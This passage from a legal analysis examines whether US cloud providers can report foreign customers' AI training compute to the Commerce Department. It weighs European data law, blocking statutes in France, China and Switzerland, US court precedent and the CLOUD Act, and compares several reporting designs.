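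The GDPR also allows disclosure to protect someone's vital interests, such as when a child has been abducted. That exception would not support routine reports on AI training.

### Feeds that rest on treaties

A treaty could provide the legal basis and the safeguards for regular reports. The provider would then have a legal obligation that European law recognizes. The EDPB expects such a treaty to give people enforceable rights, limit whom the agency can share the data with, and provide independent supervision and a way to complain.

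Ordinary treaties on legal assistance let governments ask each other for evidence, but don't provide for direct requests to companies. A company that receives a direct request should generally refer the foreign agency to its own country's authorities. A newer protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty on investigating computer crime, would let investigators ask foreign providers directly for customers' identity details in specific criminal cases. It had not taken effect when the EDPB finished its guidelines in June 2025.

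Europe has accepted bulk reporting under a treaty before. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used administrative subpoenas to obtain large numbers of payment records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks and kept copies of its European messages at a center in the United States. The subpoenas were issued under IEEPA, the statute behind the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. After newspapers revealed the program in 2006, Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken data protection law.

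The EU and the United States reached an agreement on the payment records in 2010. The Treasury still receives them in bulk, but Europol, the EU's police agency, first checks that each request is necessary and narrow enough. Treasury analysts may search the data only if they have reason to believe the person they are looking for is linked to terrorism.

Airlines also send the US government records on their transatlantic passengers under a 2012 agreement. In 2017, the Court of Justice objected to a similar draft agreement with Canada. The court accepted that airlines could send data on every passenger before arrival, but it would not let Canada keep a passenger's data after departure unless there was objective evidence that the passenger posed a risk.

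By the same reasoning, a cloud treaty could probably allow reports on every very large training run, including runs by customers nobody suspects. The agency would have to delete personal data about harmless customers. No such treaty exists, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal did not depend on one.

### Sending records to the American parent

A provider can more easily move personal data from Frankfurt to Virginia for ordinary business. In July 2023, the European Commission decided that US companies protect personal data adequately if they join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Companies join by promising the Commerce Department to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the promises. The Framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

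If the American parent has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, its German subsidiary can send it the contact details of a customer's administrator to manage the account. But the company may still not be allowed to give those details to an agency. Under the GDPR, a company that collects data for one purpose cannot freely use it for an incompatible one. If the subsidiary knows that the parent will forward every customer's file to the Commerce Department, it can hardly describe the transfer as ordinary account management.

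The law is less clear on records the parent already holds for good business reasons. If the GDPR applies to the parent directly, the parent needs its own legal basis for reporting them. Otherwise it must follow the Framework's principles, which allow exceptions where necessary to obey US law or meet national security needs. So a parent that reported to the Commerce Department under a valid rule might not break its promises under the Framework.

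A standing reporting rule could, however, endanger the Framework. The Commission based its 2023 decision on its study of how US authorities obtained data at the time, so it would have to consider whether new automatic reports on Europeans went further than necessary and whether people could challenge them. The Framework's Data Protection Review Court hears complaints about US electronic surveillance, but it probably could not hear one about a Commerce Department reporting rule.

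### Schrems and Latombe

The Court of Justice has struck down two earlier arrangements for sending data to US companies, Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, brought both cases after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both rulings to US surveillance practices that fell short of European standards for privacy and redress.

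In *Schrems II* (2020), the judges objected that US intelligence programs were not limited to what was strictly necessary. They also found that Europeans had no effective way to challenge surveillance, because the official who handled their complaints lacked independence and could not bind the intelligence agencies. Companies could still use standard contract clauses, but they had to check whether the receiving country's law would let the recipient comply with them.

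The United States responded in 2022 with an executive order that limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate. The order also led to the creation of the Data Protection Review Court. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, then challenged the Commission's 2023 decision. The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the case on September 3, 2025, and Latombe appealed on October 31. The Court of Justice had not ruled by November 19, 2026, when Duball reported on the case.

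The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds of appeal. Latombe argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges don't make them independent enough, and that the court is not a tribunal "previously established by law". He also objects that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, and that the president can secretly add to the list of purposes for bulk collection.

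The objection about prior approval is the most important for a raw-data design. The General Court read *Schrems II* as requiring only that a court be able to review bulk collection afterward. If the Court of Justice disagrees, a regular feed to any US agency would be hard to defend unless an independent body reviewed the demand before the agency received the files. If Latombe loses, companies can keep sending data to certified US firms, but providers would still lack a legal ground for reporting directly from Europe to the Commerce Department.

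A second threat to the Framework comes from *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court held on June 29, 2026 that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The European Commission's 2023 decision relied on the FTC's independence. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems's campaign group, noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in the decision and called on the Commission to withdraw it. The group also pointed out that the Review Court is part of the Justice Department and owes its independence to an executive order that the president can change.

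In July, the Board's chair asked the Commission to assess the ruling's effect (Talus 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). Officials on both sides told an industry conference in November that the Framework was not in danger. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side, not government access. *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* (Propp and Swire) also defends the complaint system.

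Klingvall's distinction is fair, since the FTC does not supervise the intelligence agencies. But it does little to reassure cloud customers, because they depend on the commercial side to stop a US provider from misusing their data. In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), Skadden considers the Commission unlikely to withdraw its decision but thinks the Court of Justice could strike it down. Nash had called the Framework "politically fragile" in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* (2025), before the Supreme Court ruled.

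If the Framework were no longer valid, providers could return to standard contractual clauses. They would again have to check whether US law undermined those clauses, and a new duty to report customers would make that check harder.

### Data about companies

The EU's Data Act, a law on access to data that has applied since September 12, 2025, could apply to a provider's reports even if they name no one. Article 32, published on EUR-Lex, restricts foreign governments' access to non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. It clearly covers the Singapore company's code on machines in Frankfurt, and its model weights if they contain no personal data. It is less clear whether Article 32 covers the bill, because the provider can argue that the bill is its own record and not the customer's data.

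Providers must take adequate technical, organizational and legal measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law, for example law protecting trade secrets. As under the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, if obeying the order could put the provider in breach of European law, it may hand over the data only on three conditions:

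- The foreign legal system requires the order to give reasons, to be proportionate and to be "specific in character", for instance by showing a sufficient link to certain suspects or offenses.
- A foreign court can review the provider's reasoned objection.
- That court can take into account the legal interests that European law protects.

A warrant for one company's files could meet these conditions. A standing rule would be hard to reconcile with the first condition, because it would apply to every customer above a threshold without linking any of them to an offense. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would also have been hard to reconcile with the second, because providers could not contest individual reports in advance.

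The 2024 proposal's 15-day deadline could also pass before a provider learns whether a foreign demand meets the conditions. The provider can ask a national authority, and may refuse the demand if it has no answer within a month. Even when the conditions are met, the provider must send the minimum amount of data permissible. It must also tell the customer first, unless the request serves law enforcement and the investigation requires secrecy.

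The Digital Omnibus would keep this three-part test. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's mark-up of the Commission's proposal (2025), Article 32 would also bind other holders of data, such as companies that arrange data sharing. A provider would have to warn any person or company whose rights a request might affect, not just its customer. If that wording becomes law, the Singapore company's business partners might learn of a demand for files that contain their trade secrets.

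On June 3, 2026, the Commission also proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set four levels of protection from foreign control for sensitive government work. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that US providers cannot meet the proposed standards because of the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data held abroad. These providers could lose public contracts under the proposal, but it would not determine whether they may report a private customer.

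### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the GDPR's rules on legal bases or foreign transfers can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. For a provider with revenue of $100 billion, the maximum fine would be $4 billion, compared with about $23 million for failing to report the Singapore company under the 2024 US proposal. If the two rules conflicted, the maximum penalties alone would give the provider more reason to obey the GDPR.

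Regulators have imposed their largest fines for data transfers over long-running transfers within companies. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending European Facebook users' data to the United States after *Schrems II*. It fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to its US headquarters without proper safeguards. All three companies said they would appeal.

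None of these fines punished a company for obeying a particular government demand. SWIFT obeyed such demands on a huge scale, but the Belgian commission closed its case in 2008 without a penalty. Regulators often struggle to learn of such disclosures, particularly if US law keeps them secret. A published rule requiring regular reports would be much easier to notice, and a group such as noyb could file a complaint the day the rule took effect.

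Regulators can also order a company to stop sending data, which may hurt it more than a fine. In March 2024, the EU's data protection supervisor found that the European Commission had broken similar rules in its use of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software. The supervisor ordered the Commission to stop certain transfers to Microsoft, and closed the case in July 2025 after both had made changes.

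Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches of Article 32 of the Data Act, so a provider may face a large fine in one country and a small one in another. The Act allows fines on the GDPR's scale for breaches of three of its chapters, but Article 32 is not in any of them.

### The American objection

US officials have long complained that European privacy law hinders legitimate security work. Their best example is WHOIS, a system for looking up who had registered an internet address, which investigators used to trace fraud and hacking. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the companies that register addresses hid most people's names and contact details from the public. That month Wilbur Ross, then US Commerce Secretary, warned that the GDPR could disrupt transatlantic cooperation.

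In September 2020, after *Schrems II*, the US government published a paper defending its surveillance safeguards. The government argued that American agencies often share intelligence with EU governments about terrorism, weapons and hostile hacking, so disclosing data to those agencies also serves European public interests. On this view, companies could sometimes rely on the public-interest exception in Article 49.

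That argument is reasonably strong for a request about a particular threat to Europe but weak for a regular feed, because most files would concern harmless customers and the exception is not meant for routine transfers. The Board's 2018 guidance also requires more than an abstract interest shared by the EU and the foreign country.

Americans also accuse Europe of a double standard, because EU governments run surveillance programs of their own and EU law leaves national security largely to the member states. The Court of Justice partly answered this charge in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), when it applied EU privacy rules to national laws that make telecom companies keep or hand over data for security purposes. But spying that governments do without making companies help remains largely outside those rules, so the complaint has some force.

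The Commerce Department saw no conflict between its 2024 proposal and European law. It was mostly right that the GDPR would allow disclosure of a corporate customer's name and number of chips, but its case was much weaker for owners' details and the date and time of each log-in. Leaving out employees' log-ins would remove part of the problem and also make the proposal easier to defend under the Fourth Amendment.

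Europe has since eased the WHOIS problem by speeding up individual requests. Under a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, companies that register domain names must keep accurate customer records and answer lawful, justified requests for those records within 72 hours.

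## How do foreign blocking statutes bind providers?

Blocking statutes protect a government's interests, not the privacy of the people in the records, so a customer's consent does not lift the ban on disclosure. Deleting employees' names from a report does not avoid the ban either, because these laws also cover business information. They usually allow disclosure through official channels. The foreign agency can ask the government of the country where the records are, often under a treaty, or the provider can ask that government for permission.

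Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Transnational Discovery* explains that the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada reacted to American antitrust lawsuits in the 1980s by giving their governments power to block demands for evidence. Those laws block disclosure only when a government uses that power. The French, Chinese and Swiss laws apply without a government order, so they are a greater obstacle to routine reports.

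### France

France's Law 68-678 of 1968 at first covered only shipping, but in 1980 Parliament extended it to economic, commercial, industrial, financial and technical information. Herzog (1981) saw the change as part of a growing effort by several countries to stop what they considered "abusive" uses of American law abroad.

France's blocking statute contains two bans, both subject to treaties. Article 1 forbids giving foreign public authorities information that could harm France's sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order. It binds French citizens and residents wherever they are, and the managers, employees and agents of any company with an office in France. Article 1 bis forbids anyone from requesting, seeking or handing over business information as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings.

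A standing report fits Article 1 better than Article 1 bis, because it doesn't relate to any proceedings. But a French prosecutor might use Article 1 bis if the US Commerce Department could rely on the reports to ban accounts or impose fines. According to Skadden's (2024) summary of a 2023 meeting, a French justice ministry official said the ministry reads the elements of the offense broadly.

Article 1 covers much less than all business data. The *Guide à usage des entreprises d'identification des données sensibles* (2022), which the employers' groups Afep and Medef wrote with the government's economic security service (SISSE), lists customer files, prices, contracts and software as possibly sensitive. But it suggests that Article 1 applies only if disclosure would do major harm and the company or its work is strategic. A business can be strategic because it supplies a company in a protected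 sector. If a French missile maker rented 5,000 AI chips from a US provider's subsidiary near Paris, Article 1 might forbid a report of that rental. It probably would not forbid a report on a French online shop. A report on the hypothetical Singapore company's bill would hardly concern France, even if a French citizen in the provider's Virginia office prepared it.

Since April 2022, a company that receives a foreign request the law might cover has had to tell SISSE "without delay", according to Debevoise's *French Blocking Statute* (2022). The duty also applies to French subsidiaries of foreign companies. SISSE consults other ministries and gives a nonbinding opinion on whether the company may hand over the information. The head of SISSE said in 2023 that opinions took 17 days on average, and nearly a month under Article 1. Both are longer than the 15-day deadline in the Commerce Department's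 2024 proposal. A provider could ask SISSE about a reporting rule before it took effect, but whether a report harms France depends partly on the customer.

An individual who breaks the law can go to prison for six months and pay a fine of €18,000. The maximum fine for a company is five times as high, or €90,000.

### China

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires organizations and individuals in China to get official approval before giving foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities any data stored there. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) notes that the requirement covers multinational companies operating in China. The law does not name the authority that gives approval (Gibson Dunn, 2021).

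Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal data. A serious breach can cost a company 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its annual revenue, compared with 5 million yuan (about $700,000) under Article 36. Regulators can also suspend the company's business under either law.

The Chinese term for law enforcement covers administrative agencies as well as police, so it could include the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. It would be risky for a provider to rely on the argument that a report meant only to show what AI developers are doing has nothing to do with enforcement. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reads Article 36 as covering any data given to foreign governments in connection with law enforcement or judicial proceedings.

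Where the provider stores the data matters more than who owns the customer. The Singapore company has a Chinese parent, but Article 36 does not cover its records because they are in Virginia and Frankfurt. It would cover the parent's ownership papers if the provider's Beijing sales office kept them on a server there. Amazon and Microsoft offer their cloud services in mainland China through separate Chinese operating companies, which a rule for US providers might not reach.

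The newer State Council Decree 835, which China published on April 13, 2026, has no such geographical limit. It contains rules against "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", meaning foreign governments' attempts to regulate conduct that China considers outside their authority. Officials first decide whether a foreign measure qualifies, considering whether it breaks international law, how closely the conduct is connected to the foreign country, and whether the measure harms China or its companies. They may then announce that it qualifies, after which no organization or individual may carry out the measure or help to do so.

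If Chinese officials made such a finding about an American reporting rule, the provider could break the decree by reporting the Singapore company from Virginia. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, warns foreign companies that "disclosing data" about Chinese parties to comply with export controls could count as carrying out a foreign measure. The decree's text on exemptions, reproduced in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), lets Chinese citizens and organizations apply for permission to comply. It does not mention foreign companies, so the American parent might have to apply through a Chinese subsidiary.

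According to CTILS, a company faces administrative penalties under the decree only if it keeps complying with the foreign measure after receiving an individual prohibition order. Even before such an order, a Chinese company that suffers losses can sue the complying company in China. The Singapore company's parent might sue the provider, for example, if a report led the provider to close the account.

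Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes a harsher tool, a "Malicious Entity List" of foreigners who promote or take part in such measures. China can freeze their assets and ban Chinese companies from dealing with them. CTILS expects the list to be used mostly against politicians, think tanks and scholars, but the wording Reed Smith describes is broad enough to cover a cloud provider. The South China Morning Post reported that the European Chamber of Commerce in China complained of the rules' "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion".

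China has already used an older set of rules in this way. On May 2, 2026, its commerce ministry ordered Chinese companies and citizens not to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of trading in Iranian oil. The order concerned trade, not data, but it shows that China will forbid compliance with a particular American measure.

### Switzerland and the European Union

Article 271 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) makes it a crime to carry out acts reserved for public officials on Swiss soil for a foreign state without permission. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison, with at least a year in serious cases. Switzerland first passed the ban in 1935 to stop foreign spying, according to Mondaq's *New precedent does not provide clear guidance*.

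In November 2021, Switzerland's highest court upheld the conviction, under Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code, of an asset manager who had given the US Justice Department files on American clients. The court accepted that people may hand over their own information to defend themselves abroad, but said private details that identify others must go through official channels. A cloud provider's report to the Commerce Department would mostly contain information about other people, so staff who collected customer files for it in Zurich would risk prosecution. The risk is less clear if staff in Virginia already have the records, because Article 271 concerns acts in Switzerland.

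The EU's own Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, usually doesn't affect the reporting of cloud customers' data. It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which mainly concern US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. IEEPA and ECRA, the likely bases for a cloud reporting rule, are not on the list. A German subsidiary would have to consider the regulation if it closed an Iranian bank's account because of American sanctions, but not if it reported the Singapore company's chip use. The European Commission can add laws to the annex, so the EU could extend the regulation to a US reporting rule if it objected strongly enough.

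### How American courts weigh the conflict

In August 1980, a French-built Rallye airplane crashed in Iowa, injuring the pilot and a passenger. When the victims sued, the two manufacturers, both owned by the French state, refused to answer some requests for evidence. They said French law let them reply only through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts ask each other for evidence.

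In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional. Five of the nine justices also refused to make American courts try it first. They called for "prior scrutiny in each case" and pointed to five considerations:

- how important the information is to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
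- whether there is another way to get it;
- how far refusal would harm important American interests, or disclosure would harm those of the country where the information is.

The French ban did not decide the matter. The majority wrote that a blocking statute is relevant only as far as its terms and enforcement show which kinds of information the foreign government really wants to protect. A law that covers nearly all business information and is rarely enforced will carry little weight. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the other four justices, feared that lower courts would balance the competing interests badly and usually choose American procedures.

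A 2015 study by Geoffrey Sant, cited in JD Supra's *Reluctance to Follow Salt River*, found that courts decided each of the four subjective factors in favor of American procedures at least four times as often as against them, and ten times as often for two of the factors. The Transnational Litigation Blog's primer adds that judges often doubt the foreign government's interest and think prosecution is unlikely. They also tend to see the American interest firsthand, while the foreign government may not appear in court at all.

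Some judges have also found that foreign law does not forbid disclosure. In *Cadence v. Syntronic* (2022), a federal magistrate judge in California ordered a company to bring computers from China for inspection. The judge held that an exception for "statutory duties" in China's personal data law covered duties under American law. According to the primer, there is a good argument that such rulings misread Chinese law, because Article 41 would achieve very little if the exception covered any foreign statute.

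US investigators have had similar success. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that refused to produce records about a company suspected of helping to finance North Korea's weapons program. The banks said Chinese law required the United States to request the records through its legal-assistance treaty with China. The judges accepted that the laws conflicted but gave more weight to US national security, and noted that China had often failed to answer such requests.

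A more recent case shows that a foreign ban can still limit what a US court orders a company to disclose. In *In re DiDi Global Inc. Securities Litigation* (2025), investors sued DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, in New York. DiDi sent more than 40,000 relevant documents to Chinese authorities for approval, then produced about 37,000 in full and 1,500 with redactions, and withheld about 2,100. In January 2025, Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered DiDi to provide a witness despite its objections under Chinese law. In March, he accepted that Chinese law barred disclosure of the withheld material and declined to order it "at least yet", partly because other defendants had already supplied most of the redacted documents. He also ordered DiDi to describe the rest properly, because it had listed nearly all of them as "government information".

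The *DiDi* ruling depended on details about particular documents. When courts decide how to punish a company for refusing to produce records, they also consider its efforts to get permission. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not have dismissed a Swiss company's claim when Swiss criminal law stopped it from producing records, though the judge could draw conclusions against the company from their absence.

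### The CLOUD Act

Congress has settled part of the question for cloud records. In 2013, federal investigators obtained a warrant for a suspected drug trafficker's emails, which Microsoft kept in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the Stored Communications Act did not reach data abroad. Congress ended the dispute by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

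The act requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. If investigators obtained a warrant for the Singapore company's model weights, a provider that controlled the Frankfurt machines could not refuse on the grounds that they were in Germany. The act only extends the reach of demands that the SCA already allows, so it does not give the Commerce Department a right to automatic reports.

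The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow a demand for content if it seems that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge then weighs the two countries' interests, the penalties the provider might face, the customer's connections to the United States, and whether investigators could get the data another way.

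Few providers can use this procedure. It covers only conflicts with the law of a government that has a special agreement with the United States and gives providers a similar right to object under its own law. The first two agreements, with the United Kingdom and Australia, took effect in 2022 and 2024. A provider worried about Chinese law cannot use the procedure, nor can one that objects to a demand for billing records rather than content. Either provider can still ask a court for the more general balancing used in *Aérospatiale*, which the CLOUD Act left in place.

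The agreements remove legal barriers so that investigators in one country can send demands directly to providers in the other. Under the act, a foreign government's order must concern serious crime and identify a specific person, account or device. It must rest on facts that reasonably justify it, and a judge or other independent authority must be able to review it. An agreement on these terms would not cover a monthly file on every large customer.

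### When the duty is permanent

All these ways of handling a conflict begin with a particular demand. A judge can weigh how much the government needs one company's bill against what a foreign government would lose by its disclosure. Under a standing reporting rule, the provider would face a deadline without a judge to weigh those interests. The provider would have to decide in advance which country's law to break, and apply that choice to every customer who crossed the reporting threshold.

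A provider that refused to report could raise the foreign law as a defense when the department tried to fine it, but by then it would already have broken the American rule. It could sue earlier to challenge the whole rule, but a judge could hardly weigh the interests of France, China and Switzerland in customers nobody had yet reported.

If providers compared only the American and French fines, they would obey the US government, because the 2024 proposal's maximum fine for failing to report the Singapore company, about $23 million, is more than 200 times the French maximum for a company.

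An employee in Paris or Zurich could go to prison for carrying out a decision made in Virginia. A provider might therefore let only its American staff prepare the reports, using records they already hold. That would reduce the risk under Swiss law and Article 36, but not under Decree 835. It would help less in France if the American parent itself has an office there, because Article 1 covers such a company's staff wherever they are.

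### Real constraints or bargaining tools

France has rarely enforced its blocking statute. Saffroy and Bastien, in *Strengthening of the French Blocking Statute*, count a single conviction, with a fine of €10,000. France's highest court decided that case in December 2007. A French lawyer working with the American side had approached a former director of an insurance company for information to use in an American lawsuit over the purchase of Executive Life, a failed Californian insurer. The case is therefore weak evidence of how France would treat a company that obeyed a foreign government under threat of a fine.

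Some French politicians have described the law as a means of resisting foreign pressure. Those proposing an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, argued that blocking laws give companies a legal excuse to refuse American demands, but only if the penalties are credible. They proposed raising the maximum fine for companies to 0.1% of revenue, which would be $100 million for a provider with revenue of $100 billion.

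French officials say the 2022 procedure has made the law more effective. At the 2023 meeting, the head of SISSE said that a lack of publicized prosecutions did not mean there were none. He reported five times as many referrals as before and said that companies and foreign parties had respected the law in 95 percent of the cases in which SISSE gave an opinion. The 95 percent figure comes from the agency that runs the system and leaves out companies that never contacted it. But Cécile Di Meglio of the French bank Société Générale said at the same meeting that SISSE's opinions often helped persuade foreign authorities to use official channels. A US Justice Department representative complained that the procedure could delay urgent investigations, such as ransomware cases.

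The Chinese rules are a more serious constraint for companies with much to lose in China. DiDi withheld documents, though China let it release more than 90 percent of them in full. Chinese officials have also punished other unauthorized transfers. Llinks (2025) reported that police fined Dior's Shanghai subsidiary in September 2025 for sending data abroad without a security review. Dior had not given the data to a foreign court or agency, so the case is only indirect evidence of how China would enforce Article 36.

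Blocking statutes work best as bargaining tools when an agency wants one set of records and can be persuaded to request it through a treaty. They are less useful against a standing rule, unless governments negotiate over the rule. Switzerland did something similar in 2013, when it set terms for its banks to get permission under Article 271 to cooperate with a US program against tax evasion. The banks could describe their American business and name some employees, but the United States still had to use a tax treaty to get the clients' names.

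## Which reporting designs are lawful?

Nearly every design for reporting cloud customers to a US agency conflicts with at least one US or foreign law, but some conflict with far fewer than others. The table compares seven designs under the law as of December 2026. It assumes that the reports go to the US Commerce Department and contain identity and usage data but no workload content, and that the provider has some customers and staff in Europe.

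| Design | Stored Communications Act | Fourth Amendment | European data law | Blocking statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feed of all foreign customers | Unlawful without a new exception | Open to challenge by providers | Mostly unlawful for personal data | Many likely conflicts |
| Reports above a compute threshold | Unlawful without a new exception | Probably lawful if the threshold is high and the report short | Company totals mostly lawful, names and log-ins mostly not | Fewer conflicts, under the same rules |
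| Flags that the provider chooses to send | Unlawful outside the existing exceptions | Little obstacle if truly voluntary | Lawful in exceptional cases | Same rules for each flag |
| Totals, with names only on legal process | Totals lawful, coded records of one customer doubtful | Probably lawful | Totals lawful, names case by case | Low risk for totals |
| Consent in the service terms | Probably lawful if the clause is specific | Weakens customers' claims but not providers' | Weak for employees and owners | No help |
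| Private clearing house | May receive records, but forwarding them all is risky | Could count as part of the government | Same grounds needed as for other transfers | Risk mainly when an agency gets the records |
| Licensing | Lawful if the customer applies or consents | Few obstacles | Company data mostly lawful, some personal data in single applications | Chinese law may stop a Chinese parent from helping |

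### Feeds and thresholds

A raw feed of data on all foreign customers has the most legal problems. A compute threshold makes the reports easier to defend under the Fourth Amendment, because courts have upheld requirements to report unusually large transactions. But the SCA protects customers' records regardless of the customer's size, so Congress would have to write an exception for threshold reports too.

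How much a provider must find out about a customer depends on the unit of the reporting threshold. If the threshold is a number of operations in a training run, the provider must learn whether the customer used its chips to train a single model, by asking or by taking detailed measurements. If the threshold is a number of chips and days, such as 1,000 advanced chips for 30 days, the provider can check it against billing records. The provider would then have no reason to start the detailed monitoring that gives customers their best privacy claim over usage data. But the agency would receive reports on companies that run popular chatbots rather than train models.

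### Flags from providers

Letting providers decide which customers to report reduces the number of files an agency receives, but each report still discloses customer records. If a provider screens 2,000 large customers and reports 100 of them to the Commerce Department, it needs an exception under the Stored Communications Act (SCA) for each of the 100. The existing exceptions would rarely apply, and the Cloud Security Act would fill that gap.

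A provider that suspects a customer can refuse service or close the account without reporting anyone, and the SCA does not require it to explain why. It might also send the department a numbered notice that an unnamed customer fits a published risk profile. The department would then have to issue a subpoena to learn the name. Even though the notice would identify nobody, a court might treat it as information about a customer.

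European law permits individual flags more readily than recurring feeds, because a provider can justify each flag separately. A flag that accuses a named person of a crime is harder to defend, because Article 10 of the GDPR generally lets private companies handle data about criminal offenses only where EU or national law authorizes it. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, so a provider should not let a classifier close a self-employed developer's account without human review. Blocking statutes apply in the same way to a single report and a monthly list.

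### When private screening becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment restricts a company's searches only if the company is acting for the government. The leading case on regulated companies is the Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Ass'n* (1989), about alcohol and drug tests for railroad workers. Federal rules required railroads to take blood and urine samples after serious accidents. The rules also allowed, but did not require, breath and urine tests in some other situations, such as when a worker had broken certain safety rules.

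The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to the optional tests, even though private railroads decided whether to give them. The federal rules overrode conflicting state laws and union contracts, and they barred railroads from bargaining away their power to test. They also gave the government a right to certain results and required any worker who refused a test to come off duty.

Congress could likewise turn cloud screening into a government search without ordering providers to screen. If a law let providers scan customers' training data, overrode contract terms that forbade this, gave the Commerce Department a right to the findings, and made providers suspend any customer who refused to be scanned, a court would probably treat the scans as government searches. A law that only lets a provider report what it already knows involves the government much less.

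A duty to report does not by itself make a company the government's agent. Federal law requires online providers to report the child sexual abuse material they find, but not to look for it. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a federal appeals court held that this duty alone did not make AOL a government agent when it scanned files. According to the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Tolbert* (2024), AOL sent its reports automatically, without anyone at the company opening the emails first.

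To decide whether a company's search was private, many courts ask whether officials encouraged it and whether the company had its own reasons for it. AOL had a business reason to keep child sexual abuse images off its network. A cloud provider also has business reasons to check who owns a customer and whether it will pay. It has no obvious business reason to search training data for biological sequences, so if it did so at officials' request, the search would be hard to call private.

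This question matters most for workload content, and perhaps for second-by-second measurements of chip use. It matters less for billing records, because a provider that reads its own bills on government orders is not searching the customer's property, and customers probably have no protected interest in the totals.

A private search that counts as the government's can still be lawful. In *Skinner*, the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to uphold both the drug and alcohol tests that federal rules required for railroad workers and those the rules only permitted. It didn't require a warrant or suspicion of a particular worker, because the tests were meant to prevent accidents. The Commerce Department could also defend compulsory scans of very large training runs as a safety measure. But a scan of a company's data could reveal far more than a breath test, and railroad workers were already in a heavily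 regulated industry.

### A private clearing house

Providers could send customer records to a private body that passed only the worrying cases to the government. The body could add up a customer's chips across several providers, so it would notice a company that had split its work to stay below a threshold. The SCA would allow providers to send the body records, though not content, because it is a private organization. But a court may decide that the body is part of the government.

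That happened to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the nonprofit that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. In *United States v. Ackerman*, an appeals court case with an opinion by Gorsuch (2016), AOL's filter stopped an email from Walter Ackerman after recognizing one of its four images. AOL sent the email to the center, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four images.

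Gorsuch held that this was a search because the analyst went further than AOL's filter had. He also held that the center was a governmental entity, or at least the government's agent, because federal law gave it duties and powers that private citizens don't have. For example, it alone had to run the national tip line, and it could lawfully receive images that other people could go to prison for keeping. When the case came back, the Tenth Circuit (2020) still let prosecutors use the evidence against Ackerman, under an exception for searches made in good faith.

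A cloud clearing house would have a better claim to be private if the industry founded and paid for it, membership was voluntary, and it had no special legal powers. One that Congress created, with government funding and compulsory reports, would look much like the center in *Ackerman*. That case interpreted the Fourth Amendment, not the SCA's definition of a government body, but relying on that difference would be risky for a provider.

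The SCA restricts service providers but generally not the companies that receive records from them, so an independent clearing house could apparently give an agency records that the provider could not. Government agencies already buy personal data from commercial brokers, and some members of Congress want to stop them. A court would be less likely to accept the use of a clearing house if providers knew that it would forward every file to the agency.

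European law gives a private clearing house one advantage over an agency, because the clearing house can sign standard contract clauses and may be able to join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. A provider's German subsidiary would still need a legal basis for sending it personal data, and the clearing house could not simply pass that data to an agency for a new purpose. Because the providers compete, antitrust law would also require the clearing house to keep each one from seeing the others' customers.

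### Totals first and names later

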